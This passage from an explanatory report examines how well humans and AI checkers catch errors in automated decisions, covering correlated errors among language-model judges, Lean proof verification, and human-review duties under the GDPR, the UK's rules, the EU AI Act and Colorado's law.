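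Stopping all automated decisions would add 9,280 cases a day to the backlog. The agency could instead keep approving claims automatically, hold refusals for a person to review, and continue existing payments. With 1,000 refusals a day and staff time to review 720, the backlog would grow by 280 a day, which the agency could tolerate for a few weeks. Writing the rule down before the audit also makes it harder to ignore unwelcome results. U.S. Bank ignored such results when it ended the tests that had exposed its missed alerts.

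### Letting AI review AI

A *machine checker* is software that examines another machine's output case by case, before or instead of a person. It can read all 10,000 files, and it may also check material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had opened the papers' code. One wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find a problem that, if real, undermined the paper's core data.

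A model can find security flaws in its own code. *Broken by Default* (2026) examined 89 pieces of AI-written code that a mathematical tool had proved to contain such flaws. When the researchers asked the model that wrote each piece to review its security, it identified the code as vulnerable in 70 cases. The test included no secure code, so it did not measure false alarms, and a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported some that did not exist. People working with a critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

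Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how often AI reviewers accept wrong code and reject correct code. They gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models 90 proposed repairs to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Of these, 55 were wrong but had passed the usual tests. The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong repairs at its lowest effort setting and 45% at the high setting. The smallest, Haiku, accepted 78% and 51%. In 315 reviews of correct repairs across all settings, the models rejected 27. A review cost about 9 cents with Opus and half a cent with Haiku.

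The sample was hard, because the usual tests had already removed the obvious failures. For 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked, so some of the acceptances were defensible. Even so, a reviewer that accepts about half of such repairs shouldn't be the only safeguard. It is good value as an extra filter, since in the earlier cost example a person who caught half of the errors cost $8 a case.

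### When two checkers miss the same error

A second checker may overlook the same things as the first system. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside statement of what a program should do can only compare the code with itself. If the reviewer also comes from the same model family as the first system, it probably shares that system's training data and blind spots.

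Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. If two checkers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the errors, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Suppose each checker misses 10% of the agency's 700 daily errors.

| Correlation between their misses | Share of errors both miss | Errors a day that both miss |
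|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 7 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 23 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 39 |
| 1 (same misses) | 10% | 70 |

Measurements since 2025 show that AI models often make the same errors, which puts them well away from the top row. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among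 people.

Large panels therefore contain fewer separate opinions than they appear to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

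The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they disagreed with most of 100 people 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have done so about 0.02% of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

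A panel doesn't always beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every judge on it. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, because weaker models could outvote it. An organisation has to test its own panel on cases with known answers. Measuring the models in pairs isn't enough, because it can underestimate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models in one test failed the same 5.2% of maths problems, more than twice the share that their pairwise correlations predicted. That figure rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among the models could have got them right.

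Buying the second checker from another company reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using signals from inside the models as well as their answers. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. Improving each checker's accuracy often helps more. Two checkers that each miss 30% of errors, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.36, will both miss about 17% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to about 14%, while lowering each checker's miss rate to 20% reduces it to about 10%.

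Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about opposite claims separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. An agency could similarly ask, in separate questions, whether a claimant qualifies and whether the claimant doesn't. The method can't detect shared errors when models consistently give the same wrong answer.

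Giving the second checker different evidence can help much more than changing the model. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI agents that proposed changes to databases and access rights, sometimes based on out-of-date records. Each action had to pass two checks. The table shows how many unsafe actions got through.

| | Both checks read the same source | Second check reads an independent source |
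|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The models were small and poor at the job, and the advantage of a separate source didn't appear in a further test on financial documents. The reasoning still applies to the agency. Two programs that read the same blurred payslip may both misread it, but the employer's own record could reveal the mistake. The separate source also has to contain the information the decision requires. Robodebt used tax records, which were an independent source, but they gave annual income and the law depended on fortnightly income.

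### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians can check proofs with a program that doesn't share an AI model's blind spots. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in full logical detail. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, then tests whether every step follows from the rules. The kernel rejects an invalid step no matter how convincing it looks or how many AI models would accept it.

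Machine checkers such as Lean allow mathematicians to accept proofs that are far too long to read quickly. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, took 17 hours to put into Lean and verify, and anyone can run the check again (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*). On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had made with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and came without a readable paper (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 27 years of full-time work to read it. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof the next day and said they had "full confidence" in it (Landymore, 2026,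 *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about such a proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Software can answer the second and third and help with the fourth. People have to answer the first, which is about meaning, but they only need to read the statement and its definitions, not the 17 million lines. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction. It audited reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced in August and found no confirmed substantive error. One reviewer had objected to a formula that lost a bar over a symbol when software extracted it from a PDF.

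Statements are short but easy to get wrong. For ordinary whole numbers in Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula with a subtraction may not mean what its author intended. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote 50 statements by hand and reviewed each in depth. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. In *AI4SLT* (2026), three false statements survived several rounds of an AI system's own review until a person constructed counterexamples. *M2F* (2026) lets AI reviewers sort statements but relies on a human expert to accept them, because the reviewing models may share the errors of the model that wrote the statements. Browning's team used AI as an additional reader and checked its findings themselves, which seems the better use of both AI and human reviewers.

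### Why a benefits decision has no proof

Lean works because mathematicians can write down exactly what they want to prove, and the proof doesn't depend on facts about the world. A benefits decision depends on whether a payslip is genuine, whether two people live as a couple, or whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment. Software can prove that a calculation follows from the recorded income and the coded rule, but not that the income is right or that the code reflects the law. Predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, can't be proved at all.

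A machine can check some parts of a decision exactly. Zheng and colleagues tested database guards, which block a change if a required condition doesn't hold at the moment of the change. When the guard covered the whole condition, no unsafe change got through in 216 trials. A guard that checked the technical state of the database but not whether a manager had approved the change prevented only the technical failures. The agency could block any payment above the legal maximum, or any refusal issued before the deadline for sending documents has passed. It would still need a person, or an audit sample, to find out whether the claimant had a good reason for missing the appointment.

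## Meeting a legal duty of human review and proving it

Several laws give people rights over individual decisions, so an agency may have to involve a person even if its software makes few mistakes. An audit sample can show that 98% of refusals are right, but it can't show that anyone considered a particular claimant's case. The agency needs a record of what the reviewer did to prove that.

### Europe's limits on decisions without people

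Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

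An organisation can therefore have its staff decide each case, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or let software decide under an exception and offer a review to anyone who asks. Having staff decide is expensive, so organisations are tempted to have someone merely sign off on the software's decisions. European data protection regulators rejected this in guidance revised in 2018. They expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

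The GDPR also requires organisations to show that they comply. Uber failed to do so in 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and noted that Uber hadn't shown what qualifications they had.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, a 2019 paper on quasi-automation, Ben Wagner proposes criteria for real human involvement, including how much time, information and support reviewers get, how qualified they are, and whether they can change the outcome. Courts and regulators consider similar factors, but European law doesn't set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

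A machine's score can count as a decision even if another organisation issues the final one. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. But a lender usually can't explain a score it bought, so applicants could have had no one who was obliged to explain it. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

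The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. This is good evidence that the score mattered, but like the Spanish police's 95% agreement, it can't show whether anyone also read the file. A lender that says its staff decide independently needs other evidence, such as a log of the documents they opened.

### The UK's new test

Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict or evaluate something about a person.

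The new articles define the test more openly than before but make it less important. British organisations can now generally let software make a decision unless it uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. An office with too many cases to review therefore has less reason to pretend that staff decide them all. It can describe the process as automated and have its reviewers handle the cases people challenge, although this does little for claimants who don't know they can object.

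In 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions. An organisation that relies on the draft's wording should check whether a final version has replaced it.

### What the EU AI Act requires of the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly governs how companies design "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reverse or ignore a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

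These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

A supplier could satisfy much of Article 14 with a clear screen and a working stop button, while its customer gives each reviewer 500 cases a day. The customer is arguably not giving its reviewers the support that Article 26 requires. But the Act sets no maximum caseload, so the customer has to work one out and be ready to defend it.

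### Colorado's presumption

In the US state of Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 replaces a 2024 law on AI and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the new law covers software that helps make, guide or assist decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits. The software's output must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning it affects the outcome and is more than a *de minimis* (negligible) factor.

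The attorney general's office had to decide what counts as a negligible factor. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two options. The first would treat only a trivial or incidental factor as negligible, while under the second a factor could also be negligible if independent information played a significantly larger role. Suppose an AI score counts for a fifth of an applicant's mark, and interviews and work samples count for the rest. The law would cover the score under the first option but perhaps not under the second. The office chose the second option in its October draft, as the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had wanted.

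Under both options, the law would presume that software's output had materially influenced a decision if the software scored, ranked or recommended a person, the decision-maker saw the output before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with it. The Chamber objected in a letter by Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer had independently reached the same conclusion as the software. That would happen more often with better software.

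The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, and the presumption now seems broader. In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text, under which the presumption applies when the employer reviews a score or recommendation "before or during the decision-making process". The employer no longer appears to have to agree with the score for the presumption to apply, but a decision that went against the score is one kind of evidence the employer can use to rebut it. An employer should check the newsletter's quotations against the attorney general's text before relying on them.

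In an example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, whereas a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list can't. According to Staney, the evidence can include a review of substantial other information, and the authority, expertise and "time reasonably necessary" to carry it out. The options published in August did not list time. If the adopted rules list it, an employer's caseload figures become part of its defence.

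Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But the applicant can't see how the manager reached the decision, while the employer can easily keep a record, so it is reasonable to ask the employer for proof. The presumption also only helps determine whether the law covers the software, not whether anyone discriminated.

More seriously, staff might reject a few good recommendations just to create evidence of independence. An employer could instead have managers write down their judgement before they see the score, which one of the August options listed as evidence. That would prove independence but might not improve decisions. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who answered first caught no more of the AI's errors.

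California's rules take effect on the same day but use a different test. They apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. Software doesn't do so if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan points out that California's rules also exempt many smaller businesses, while Colorado's law does not.

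Colorado's law does not cover tools that people use only to summarise, organise or present information for human review of administrative processing, so it could miss some software that influences decisions. For example, a Home Office asylum summary can change a decision by omitting a fact, even though it contains no score or recommendation.

### Reviewing a decision again

A person harmed by a covered decision can ask for a "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defines this as a review that could change the outcome. The reviewer should, if feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, and senior managers must not steer the result. Covered software may not be used to assist the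 review. Staney reports that the adopted rules keep the ban on such software, along with deadlines of 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review.

The draft illustrates the difference between checking a program and checking its answer. A property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because of recorded rule violations, although investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the same program again would only repeat the mistake, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In another example, a shop refuses someone a credit card. The reviewer only has to confirm that the program worked and that the applicant's credit score was below the minimum.

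The shop's reviewer could therefore uphold a bad rule that the program had applied correctly, much as someone who checked only Robodebt's arithmetic would have approved a false debt. The draft partly guards against this by calling for a look at further evidence if the program may have used the wrong factors, but the reviewer first has to suspect that it did.

A company that receives more requests for human review than it can complete will eventually miss the 45-day deadline. Suppose 100 people ask for a review each working day and staff can complete 65. The backlog grows by 35 requests a working day, and after about 12 weeks a new request will take longer than 45 days. The company can't use the same kind of software to speed up the reviews, so it has to hire reviewers or make fewer decisions that people want to challenge.

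A company could also argue that some reviews aren't commercially reasonable. Under the draft, that depends on factors such as the harm, whether it can be undone, the cost and the size of the company. When a refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable unless the company proves otherwise.

This may have little effect in January. Staney reports that the rules had been adopted but were not final in early December, and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

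### A record of what the reviewer did

A usable record has to cover both the individual case and the conditions the reviewer worked under. In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight. The checklist recommends most of what an organisation would need to prove, though it is not a formal compliance test. The table combines the checklist with the records that Colorado's August draft required for reviews on request.

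| What to record | Details | What the record could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the reviewer opened and decided the case, and the caseload that day | Approvals in bulk, or too little time to read |
| Information seen | Which original documents were available and which the reviewer opened | Decisions based only on a score or summary |
| Authority | The outcomes the reviewer could choose, and whether they could halt the system | A form that leaves out a lawful outcome |
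| Training | Subject knowledge, the system's known faults, and the date of the last training | Training that predates the current software |
| Decision | The machine's recommendation and the reviewer's decision, stored separately | Overrides, and errors that review has hidden |
| Reasons | The fact or document that supports the decision, for approvals as well as overrides | The same sentence pasted into many files |

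An entry for one case could be short, and software can fill in everything except the reviewer's reason. For example, a reviewer with 36 files that day opens a claim at 10:02, reads the payslips and the claimant's letter, and decides at 10:13. The software had recommended refusal because the claimant's income had risen above the limit. The reviewer approves the claim and writes, "March payslip includes £900 of arrears for January. Monthly income is below the limit." Another official can check that reason in a minute. "Reviewed and considered all evidence" would be useless, because a reviewer could write it without opening the file.

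The record shows that the reviewer had a real chance to change the outcome, but not how often reviewers notice errors. The EDPS therefore recommends planting errors where this is safe, and periodically testing how staff decide without the machine. It also suggests reporting to management on measures such as the error detection rate and the override rate. The error detection rate is much more useful, because excellent and careless reviewers can have the same override rate.

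The checklist also suggests sampling decision logs and gives 10% as an example. A fixed percentage is a poor guide to how many cases an office needs to review. For the agency with 10,000 decisions a day, fully re-examining 10% of them at ten minutes each would take 167 hours a day, more than its reviewers have. An office with 200 decisions a month would examine only 20. If it found no errors in those 20, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

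For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check the case independently. A second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors, both will miss 16% when their misses are unrelated, but 28% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5 because both saw the same persuasive recommendation. The record should therefore show whether the second reviewer saw the first one's decision.

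The EDPS also says that a system is not ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. Good records of how often reviewers had to intervene can therefore be evidence against the organisation that kept them, which may be why few organisations publish them.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Laws that require human oversight may do harm even when organisations follow them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others emphasised staff's freedom to depart from the machine's advice, or required meaningful human involvement.

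Green argues that all of these policies assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the research suggests that they can't reliably. As a result, Green argues, the policies make the public feel safer without making the algorithms any better. An agency that wants to use a faulty or unfair algorithm can point to the official who signs each decision, and critics then focus less on whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

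The experiments described earlier support a milder version of the first claim. The value of reviewers depends so much on the task and the working conditions that a law can't assume it. This makes the second claim more persuasive. If half of all fire doors didn't close, having one wouldn't prove that a building was safe. Similarly, an agency that hasn't tested its reviewers can't prove that review works by showing that it has them.

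Green would require approval before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It would then publish this justification and wait for democratic review and approval. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or didn't suit the decision, the agency couldn't use it, even with a human reviewer.

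A benefits office would have to test its reviewers before launch. If they caught 60% of planted errors when reviewing 36 files a day, that result would not justify a plan to give them 500 files a day. Robodebt's officials would have had to defend income averaging in public, despite their own legal advice against it.

Public approval can fail too. Australian ministers promoted Robodebt, and Dutch courts upheld the strict reading of the childcare rules for years. Voters may approve a harsh system that affects only people on benefits. Approval also covers only the software as it was at the time, so the agency would need new approval after any major change, and claimants might wait months for an improvement that everyone wanted. Green's proposal would work best if the law set a minimum standard of evidence that a popular vote couldn't waive.

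### What a person can provide besides accuracy

One reply to Green is that human review has a purpose even if it doesn't reduce errors. Someone who is about to lose their home may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person who can understand it, and may feel degraded if only a program considers the case. Green acknowledges the philosopher Reuben Binns's related argument that justice for individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical questions or depends on context.

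People can also deal with exceptions that the rule's writers did not foresee, such as a claimant whose income rose for one month because an employer paid overdue wages. And a claimant who appeals needs somebody who can listen, explain the decision and change it.

These are strong arguments for hearing people who object, but weak ones for having officials sign every recommendation. A claimant gains no dignity from 50 seconds of attention by an official who hasn't opened the file. The signature may even be an insult, because it lets the agency tell the claimant that a person considered the case. An official who never reads the claimant's letter also can't recognise an exception in it.

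Much of this is compatible with the proposal, because Green doesn't want to abandon human judgement. The disagreement is about a review that claimants value but that tests show doesn't improve decisions. An agency could reasonably keep the review for people who ask for it, as long as the agency doesn't present it as protection against the machine's errors. Imposing it on everyone is harder to justify, because other claimants would wait longer for their money.

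### Who should take the blame

The phrase "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who explained it in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Many accounts emphasised the pilots' mistakes more than the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

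An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to identify her correctly. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator was partly at fault, but Uber had given one person the task of watching for rare failures, which people do badly.

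Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that Colorado's law divides liability for discrimination between the developer and the user of the software according to how much each was at fault. The law also voids contract terms that would shift this liability to someone else, so a software company can't make its customers agree to pay for its share. This divides liability between organisations, but it doesn't settle how an employer should divide responsibility between a manager and a reviewer.

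The fairest rule is to hold people responsible for what they could control. A manager who gives each reviewer 500 files a day, or about 50 seconds per file, should be responsible for errors that nobody could find in that time. Whoever designed the form should be responsible if it lacks an option that reviewers need, and whoever maintains the database should be responsible if staff report a wrong record and nobody corrects it. A reviewer who had enough time and opened the decisive letter should be responsible for ignoring it.

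After a serious mistake, the agency could give the same file, disguised and with the same time limit, to ten other reviewers. If seven of them also miss the error, disciplining the first reviewer won't prevent the next error. This fits the EDPS's advice to look for the underlying cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat.

The manager who sets the caseload could also sign a monthly statement of the caseload and the latest catch rate. If reviewers catch 60% of errors at 36 files a day and 20% at 100, a manager who chooses 100 has knowingly accepted the lower rate. Managers might avoid the test, so somebody outside their department should run it. Reviewers also need a way to refuse an impossible workload. The EDPS recommends that they have the authority to halt the whole system, without risking punishment, if they suspect a general fault. A caseload that no one can read is a good reason to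 use that authority.
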